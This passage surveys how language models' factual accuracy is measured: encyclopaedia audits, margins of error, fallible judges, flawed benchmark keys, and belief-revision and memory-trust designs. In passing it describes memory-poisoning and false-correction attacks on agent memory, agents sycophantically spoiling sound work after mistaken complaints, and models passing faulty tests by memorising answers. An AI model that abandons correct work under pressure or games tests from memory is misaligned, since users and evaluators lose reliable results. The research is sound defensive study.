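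Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random GPT-5-mini articles, and Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the subjects. For those articles, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. (The website paper gives these figures for "a uniform random sample", which leaves out the condition that Wikipedia covers the subject.)

If $n_s$ claims are supported and $n_r$ refuted, out of $N$ in total, then

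$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_r} \qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{n_s}{N}$$

The audit reports a precision of 97.1%, which leaves out undecided claims, and a true rate of 68.4%, which counts them as failures. Either figure alone would be misleading. If we take the judge's verdicts at face value, the share of claims that are true is between 68.4%, if every undecided claim is false, and 98.8%, if every one is true.

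The two figures do not quite fit together, though. Dividing 68.4 by 68.4 + 1.2 gives 98.3%, not 97.1%. The reason is that Saeed and Razniewski calculate each figure separately for every article and then average over articles. A made-up example with two articles shows the effect:

| | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Precision | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
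| Article B | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50% | 10% |
| Average of the two articles | | | | 70% | 50% |
| All 20 claims pooled | 10 | 2 | 8 | 83% | 50% |

Pooling the claims and averaging over articles give the same true rate because both articles have ten claims. They give different precision because the average weights the articles equally, even though article B has only two decided claims. In the real audit, precision is lower when averaged over articles than when pooled, which suggests that refuted claims made up a larger share of decided claims in articles where few claims could be decided using Wikipedia.

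The methods paper treats the undecided claims as knowledge that the evidence does not cover. The abstract of the website paper allows that they may be plausible inventions. This more careful reading of the same data seems right to me.

Some of these claims are certainly true. On the page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims, and other websites supported five more.

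For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched a list of approved sites and found usable evidence on 311. It supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%. If every article had the same number of claims, the evidence would support about 57% of the claims across all 1,000 articles and refute about 1%. The remaining 42% would be undecided or have no evidence to check them against.

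The refuted share is far below the 19.5% of triples that the GPTKB v1.5 judge called false. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each judge treated claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. The two versions of GPTKB show how much the choice of labels affects the true rate. For GPT-4o-mini, the judge had four labels and marked 31% of triples as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. For GPT-4.1, the true rate was 75.5%. Without the plausible triples, precision is 79% for both.

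### Why the true rate falls with distance

Saeed and Razniewski also sampled articles by their distance from Vannevar Bush:

| Steps from the seed | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
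| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |

The crawl moves from famous subjects to obscure ones. Wikipedia has fewer pages on the obscure subjects, and those pages can be used to confirm or refute fewer claims. The true rate falls by 38 points because more claims are undecided and fewer are supported, while the refuted share hardly changes. About 96% of the subjects are at least four steps from the seed, so the random sample closely resembles the row for five steps.

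Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods as it moves outwards. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because the refuted share is a share of all claims, and the evidence confirms or refutes fewer of them at each step. Among decided claims, the share refuted rises from 1.3% at two steps to 3.5% at six. The rows for two to six steps each cover only 100 to 200 articles, so some of this rise may be chance, but the rise is a reason to doubt that the undecided claims are as reliable as the decided ones.

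In GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found no clear fall in accuracy with distance, even though distant entities were less often in Wikidata. Their judge received search results for the subject and object of each triple, while the LLMPEDIA judge received one Wikipedia page per subject. That difference could explain why the true rate falls with distance in LLMPEDIA but not in GPTKB v1.5.

A true rate depends on which claims are checked and what evidence they are checked against. On 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia, GPT-5-mini's true rate was 86.0%. Even when three models started from the same seed, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three encyclopaedias. The Llama model's true rate was 79.1% on a sample of these shared subjects and 64.5% on a sample from its own crawl, so a fair comparison between models has to use the same subjects.

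The true rate also depends on the prompt. In a trial with 500 articles per setting, GPT-5-mini's true rate was 89.5% with the standard settings, 93.0% when the model first wrote itself a fact sheet, and 84.6% when it reasoned a little longer before writing.

### How far a sample can be off

If a random sample of $n$ facts contains a share $p$ of true ones, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

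For the 1,000 triples with $p = 0.755$, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0136, or about 2.7 percentage points. For the 100 triples that Hu and colleagues assessed by hand, with $p = 0.75$, it is 1.96 × 0.0433, or about 8.5 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. The size of the database hardly affects the margin, so 1,000 labels give about the same margin for 100 million triples as for one million.

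The automatic judge rated 19.5% of triples false, and the manual check 14%. With margins of error of 2.5 and 6.8 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. The close match between 75.5% and 75% is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a sample of 100 could have missed a gap of several points.

Breaking a sample down by subject makes the margins of error much wider. Ghosh and colleagues report that 72.7% of the political triples were true, 27.3% false and none merely plausible, and they suggest that the model reflects how polarised political debate is. Those percentages match 8 and 3 out of 11. If there were only 11 political triples, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points, which is too wide for the result to need an explanation.

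The formula also assumes that the facts are independent, but claims from the same article are not. For example, if Wikipedia has only a short page on a subject, most of the claims about it will be undecidable. For the most-edited subjects, ten independent claims per article and a true rate of 86% would give the rates for individual articles a standard deviation of 11 points, but the actual standard deviation was 28.9 points. The variance is therefore about seven times larger than it would be if the claims were independent, so ten claims from one article provide about as much information as one and a half independent claims.

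Treating the article as the unit is safer and gives a margin of error of $\pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between articles and $n$ is the number of articles. If the 567 articles behind the 68.4% vary as much as those on the most-edited subjects, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. Treating all 5,670 or so claims as independent would give 1.2 points.

### Correcting for a fallible judge

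More samples do not help if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true facts and rejects 90% of false ones, so that it wrongly accepts the other 10%. If the real share of true facts is $p$, the share it accepts is

$$0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to the observed 0.755 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{0.755 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = \frac{0.655}{0.85} \approx 0.771$$

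or 77.1%. As a check, 771 of 1,000 facts would then be true, and the judge would accept 732 of them plus 23 of the 229 false ones, which makes 755.

The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, but they need not:

| True facts accepted | False facts rejected | Real share implied by an observed 75.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77.1% |
| 95% | 70% | 70.0% |
| 85% | 90% | 87.3% |
| 85% | 70% | 82.7% |

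These estimates span 17 points, far more than the sampling error of 2.7 points. The correction also widens the sampling error to 3.1 points, because it divides by 0.85. If a judge accepted true and false facts equally often, the denominator would be zero and its verdicts would carry no information.

The correction requires measuring the judge's accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The person confirmed 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "undecidable" ones. Overall, the person labelled 37 claims "supported", compared with the judge's 33, and Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements therefore largely cancel out.

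That holds for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the actual audit "supported" was 57 times as common as "refuted". If only 29 in 33 of the supported verdicts are right, the 68.4% falls to 60.1%. Counting every rejected verdict of the other two kinds as "supported" would add back only about 2 points. The review therefore suggests a true rate of 60 to 62%, but it covered only 33 supported verdicts, so the margin of error is nearly 8 points and 68.4% remains possible.

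The false rate is even less certain. If the evidence refuted the four claims that the judge wrongly marked as supported, the false rate would be about 9% instead of 1.2%. If the evidence did not address them, the rate would stay near 1%. The published totals suggest the lower rate, but they contain a mistake. They show that the person marked 24 claims as refuted, yet the same person confirmed 27 refuted verdicts.

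### Errors in the answer key

Benchmarks such as MMLU supply an answer key, so they need no judge, but keys contain errors too, as did the labels from Freebase and some of the GPQA questions. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) measured the errors in MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions in each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original source where they could. They asked whether the question and the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key gave that option.

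More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had an error. The estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%, because it weights subjects by size. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, including one whose marked answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. When scored only on the virology questions without errors, one Llama model rose from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to joint first.

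An error rate of 6.49% is large next to the 9.8% of questions on which GPT-4.1 is marked wrong. If the model never matches the key on a faulty question, its score of 90.2% means that it answers 96.5% of the sound questions correctly. If it matches the key on half of the faulty questions, it answers 93.0% of the sound ones correctly. Either way, correcting the key widens the gap between GPT-4.1's test score and the accuracy of its triples. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions, which may mean that they had memorised the key.

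Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used a less laborious method to clean samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models, and people inspected only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one that changes the number of cow stalls from ten to twenty. They call the cleaned samples platinum benchmarks.

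Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 26 were badly written and one had the wrong answer, for a total of 9% (the paper's introduction gives 5%). In SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems, 30 of 300 questions had such faults. These counts are minimums because the method counts a question as sound when the models agree with the answer key, so nobody checks a question if every model shares the key's mistake.

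Cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP. The remaining errors were real. For example, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. Experts also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their labels with those of Gema and colleagues and found one disagreement, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

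In programming, the gold label is usually a set of tests that a correct solution should pass. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real problems in open-source software, and three engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Many tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

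OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had put the rate at 5 to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

A model can still pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer, so a high score on such a test can reflect memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it.

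OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation after finding that almost 30% of the tests were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions specified a single space while the hidden test required two. OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If none of the broken tasks could be solved from their descriptions, no model could score much above 70% without guessing or remembering what the tests required.

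## A small system that combines consistency, source records and revision

A user who knows that about three quarters of a model's statements are true still doesn't know which ones to doubt. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) presents a program that tries to show this for each answer. The program runs on top of a fixed language model and decides whether to assert an answer, hedge it or decline to give one. It combines self-consistency (here, agreement among repeated answers to one question) with a record of sources and a rule for revising stored beliefs.

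### How firmly the layer may assert an answer

The layer first searches its own store for an answer. If it finds none, it queries the model, then searches a small set of documents, then tries to derive the answer with a rule. The step that succeeds determines whether the source type is model memory, retrieval or inference. Anything the user states during the session has a fourth type, user statement. The type depends only on how the answer arrived, so no classifier is needed to assign it.

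The layer's confidence in an answer is the lower of two numbers, the average probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens and the share of eight further samples that match the answer. An answer with an average probability of 0.94 that matches only four of the eight samples therefore gets a confidence of 0.5. Cochinescu chose this rule so that one inflated measure could not produce a firm assertion, and accepted that one noisy measure would sometimes cause needless hedging.

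A fixed table then limits the wording, where a light hedge expresses less doubt than a heavy one:

| Source type | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model memory | Decline | Heavy hedge | Assert |
| Retrieval | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| Inference | Decline | Heavy hedge | Light hedge |
| User statement | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

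The layer never flatly asserts an inference or a user's claim, however high its confidence.

### When the layer accepts a correction

A system that accepted every correction would drop true beliefs whenever a user was mistaken. The layer accepts a correction to a stored belief only if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or a document supports the new value. Otherwise it keeps the belief and logs the refusal. If it has no stored belief on the subject, it accepts the correction unconditionally.

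Using the lower of two confidence measures makes the layer assert less, but it also makes more beliefs easy to change, because more of them fall below 0.75. The layer accepts a correction to one of these weak beliefs even when a document contradicts the new value, and Cochinescu acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite any of them. The layer then stores the new value with a fixed confidence of 0.85. A false correction can therefore turn a weak belief into a strong one, which a later true correction can replace only with support from a document.

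Cochinescu illustrates the rules with a five-turn exchange. With the capital of Nigeria as an invented subject, it goes like this:

1. The user asks for the capital. The model answers "Lagos" with a confidence of 0.9, and the layer asserts and stores it.
2. The user replies that the capital is Abuja. No document supports this, so the layer keeps "Lagos" and logs the refusal.
3. The user repeats the correction, and this time a document supports it. The layer stores "Abuja" as a user statement, logs the change and admits the error, giving the old and new values.
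4. The user asks again, and the layer answers "Abuja". The log explains the change, so the test does not count the two answers as a contradiction.
5. The user asks a question for which the layer finds no candidate answer, and it declines to guess.

In this version, the refusal in the second turn preserves an error, because Abuja has been Nigeria's capital since 1991. The layer also has no trigger for withdrawing conclusions that depended on "Lagos", whereas a truth maintenance system would have one.

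### Results against known answers

Cochinescu tested the layer on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, using the capitals of 60 countries and the continents that follow from them. The model knew 45 of the capitals. The test used 120 scripted conversations of 24 turns each, and half of the users' statements and corrections were false. The documents covered 34 of the countries, and one entry was out of date.

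Compared with a version that asserted everything, the layer cut the rate of confidently asserted falsehoods from 8.7% to 1.8%. It answered fewer questions (83% against 92.5%) but was right slightly more often when it answered (92.4% against 90.6%). A version without limits by source type had a rate of 3.1%, so most of the reduction came from the confidence thresholds.

The results for corrections depend heavily on whether the layer already had a belief:

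| | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No stored belief | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| Stored belief | 12 of 27 (44%) | 19 of 131 (15%) |
| All scored corrections | 105 of 120 (88%) | 81 of 193 (42%) |

The gap in the bottom row passed a check that Cochinescu had set in advance, but most of it comes from unconditional acceptance. The middle row, which Cochinescu calculated afterwards, is a better test of the rule. Its gap of 30 percentage points has a 95% interval of 9 to 54 points when the calculation allows for repeated questions about the same countries. The gap also depends on the documents, because with fewer or older ones the layer would find support for fewer true corrections.

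Four of the seven checks set in advance failed. Two of them, one for each confidence measure, compared the layer's wording with its accuracy, treating a heavy hedge as 30% confidence, a light hedge as 60% and an assertion as 90%. The version that asserted everything did almost perfectly in these comparisons because about 90% of its answers were right. The layer did much worse because its 660 lightly hedged answers were right 96.8% of the time. Of these, 609 were inferences, which the table does not allow the layer to assert.

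Another check required the store to reduce self-contradiction by at least three percentage points. The rate fell from 2.9% to zero, just short of the target. It started low because the model always chose its most probable next word and so rarely contradicted itself even without the store. In the last failed check, the source types lowered the rate of confident falsehoods by 1.2 points, short of the two-point target.

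### Why assertions were less reliable than hedges

After seeing these results, Cochinescu added a check that computed the AUC (the same measure as AUROC), with the firmness of the wording as the score and ties counted as half. To pass, the AUC had to be at least 0.60 with each confidence measure on its own. It was 0.66 with agreement across samples but 0.41 with token probability, which is worse than guessing, so this check failed too.

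The accuracy of the answers at each level shows what went wrong:

| Confidence measure | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 77% | 96% | 80% |
| Agreement across samples | 77% | 97% | 95% |

With token probability, the layer's flat assertions were right less often than its light hedges. The model gave some fluent mistakes a high probability, including 0.94 for an outdated capital, and the layer asserted them, while the table limited accurate inferences to a hedge. When Cochinescu used the same token probabilities without the source limits, the AUC was 0.57. The AUC of 0.41 therefore describes this signal combined with this table, not token probability in general. Its 95% interval also includes 0.5 if countries, rather than conversations, are the independent units.

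The source limits may even have made the ordering worse. With the two confidence measures combined, the full layer had an AUC of 0.65 and the version with only thresholds had an AUC of 0.72, though the intervals overlap.

Token probability has done better elsewhere. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested two 3-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA. A score based on token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 for one and 0.89 for the other, but these figures are rough because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports that confidence in just the first token of an answer beat agreement among ten samples in most of six comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points of AUROC. As Ding's audit showed, agreement can be a weak guide on larger models. An engineer would have to test both measures on the model they are using.

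### The configuration that passed

Cochinescu then ran the layer with agreement as its only confidence measure. This version had to reach an AUC of 0.60, and its accuracy when it answered had to stay within five percentage points of the version that asserted everything. It reached an AUC of 0.66 and was 2.8 points more accurate. A fresh set of conversations gave similar results.

The AUC is weak confirmation, since Cochinescu knew it from the earlier runs and had chosen the configuration because of it. Only the accuracy result was unknown beforehand. The fresh conversations also reused the 60 facts and the eight stored samples for each, so they could not show whether the layer would work on other facts.

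The number of facts matters more than the number of conversations, because conversations about the same capital are no more independent than claims from the same LLMPEDIA article. The 95% intervals change a great deal when the calculation resamples countries instead of conversations:

| Measure | Result | Interval by conversation | Interval by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
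| Difference in accuracy | +2.8 points | +1.6 to +4.2 | +0.6 to +5.7 |

When calculated by country, the first interval includes the result expected from guessing, and the second goes beyond the five-point limit. Cochinescu concludes that the test needs more facts before anyone uses the layer in a study with people.

### What an admission of error guarantees

The layer can acknowledge an error only if its log contains a matching accepted change. All 42 revisions that it marked as acknowledged had one, but the design guaranteed this, so the test confirmed only that the program worked as intended. In 11 of the 42 cases, a document had overridden a stored belief, and the user saw an ordinary answer that didn't acknowledge an error.

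The other 31 were explicit admissions of error, one for each user correction of a stored belief that the layer accepted. Of these corrections, 12 were true and 19 were false, so 61% of the admissions gave a false value as the right one. The rule was about three times as likely to accept a true correction as a false one, but false corrections of stored beliefs were almost five times as common in this test. If users were usually right, most admissions would be correct.

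The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse. The layer accepted 197 changes. For 155 of them it had no stored belief on the matter, and it logged those without telling the user. Ten of the 31 admissions retracted a value that the layer had stored but not yet stated in that conversation.

### Checking a complaint before acting on it

A correction can also be a reason to check the work again. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before reading the user's reply. If an agent was at least 50% confident in a claim and the user's complaint was vague, it kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, it ran a check and changed the work only if the check found an error.

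Bui tested this method on 20 reports and calculations with each of five Gemini models. Without it, the agents spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts after mistaken complaints. With it, they spoiled nine. After valid corrections, they fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the method and 24 without it. When the agents wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 34 of the sound drafts. On a separate set of academic questions, telling the models to be stubborn reduced such reversals only by making them reject valid hints as well.

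Cochinescu's layer also relies on confidence from before the correction, but it can check only by looking in its documents. Neither method helps much if the earlier confidence was misplaced. In Bui's tests on financial questions, smaller models that kept wrong calculations became less accurate.

### Trust that depends on the source

Some memory systems judge a claim by how confidently someone words it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that this is easy to exploit. A program that rated claims by their wording gave false statements an average reliability of 0.96 when they sounded authoritative, and 0.25 when they sounded hesitant. Singh's remedy is to cap the rating according to the channel:

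$$r = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{confidence of the wording})$$

With the reliability of web pages capped at 0.2, 50 false reports failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones. In the odds calculation from the Mill Street example, a report with reliability $r$ multiplies the odds of its claim by $r/(1-r)$ when there are two possible values. At 0.2 this is 1/4, so each extra report makes the claim *less* likely. At 0.5 the odds stay the same, which fits Singh's finding that the defence holds up to a cap of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

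The same arithmetic treats a true report from a distrusted source as evidence against what it reports. When a correct source had a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a larger drop in a memory that ranks records partly by trust. When the records containing the answers came through an untrusted channel, a strong preference for trusted sources cut accuracy from 86% to 4%.

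A cap on a claim must also apply to anything the system derives from that claim. If a trusted tool repeats a false web page and the memory records only the tool as the source, the claim gets the tool's higher cap. In Singh's simulation, false reports then succeeded every time, and failed again once the repeated claims kept the original page's cap. Singh did not build the tracking this requires. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a design in which a derived note inherits the lowest trust among its sources. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) passes an "untrusted" label along recorded links between memories. Cochinescu's table sets the same limit for all inferences, whether they rest on a document or on a user's claim.

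Ordinary summarising can remove a claim's source and any doubt expressed about it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned hesitant remarks about a person's access rights into flat statements of fact. Agents then mostly acted on the confident wording, regardless of which source the record named. Three of the models made the right decision every time when they could also consult a reliable staff directory.

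### Answers that must cite a stored source

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) stores every item with its origin, its creation time and a link to the underlying evidence. An answer may cite only items that the system opened while working on the question, and every claim in the answer needs support from a cited item. Otherwise, the system must abstain. New information does not overwrite old information, so a user can still see what the memory held before a correction.

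With its best models, the system answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two tests of memory over long conversations. The LoCoMo score is about as high as the test can measure, since an audit that Singh cites found errors in roughly 6.4% of its reference answers. Zhu and Wu did not test the citation rule separately, so we don't know how much it contributed to these scores.

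Zhu and Wu's argument that the rule makes fabrication structurally impossible seems too strong. A program can ensure that the system has opened every item it cites, but a language model still has to judge whether the item supports the claim. A correctly cited item can also be false. Zhu and Wu leave to future work how to calibrate the system's confidence and how to choose between sources that give different versions of a fact.
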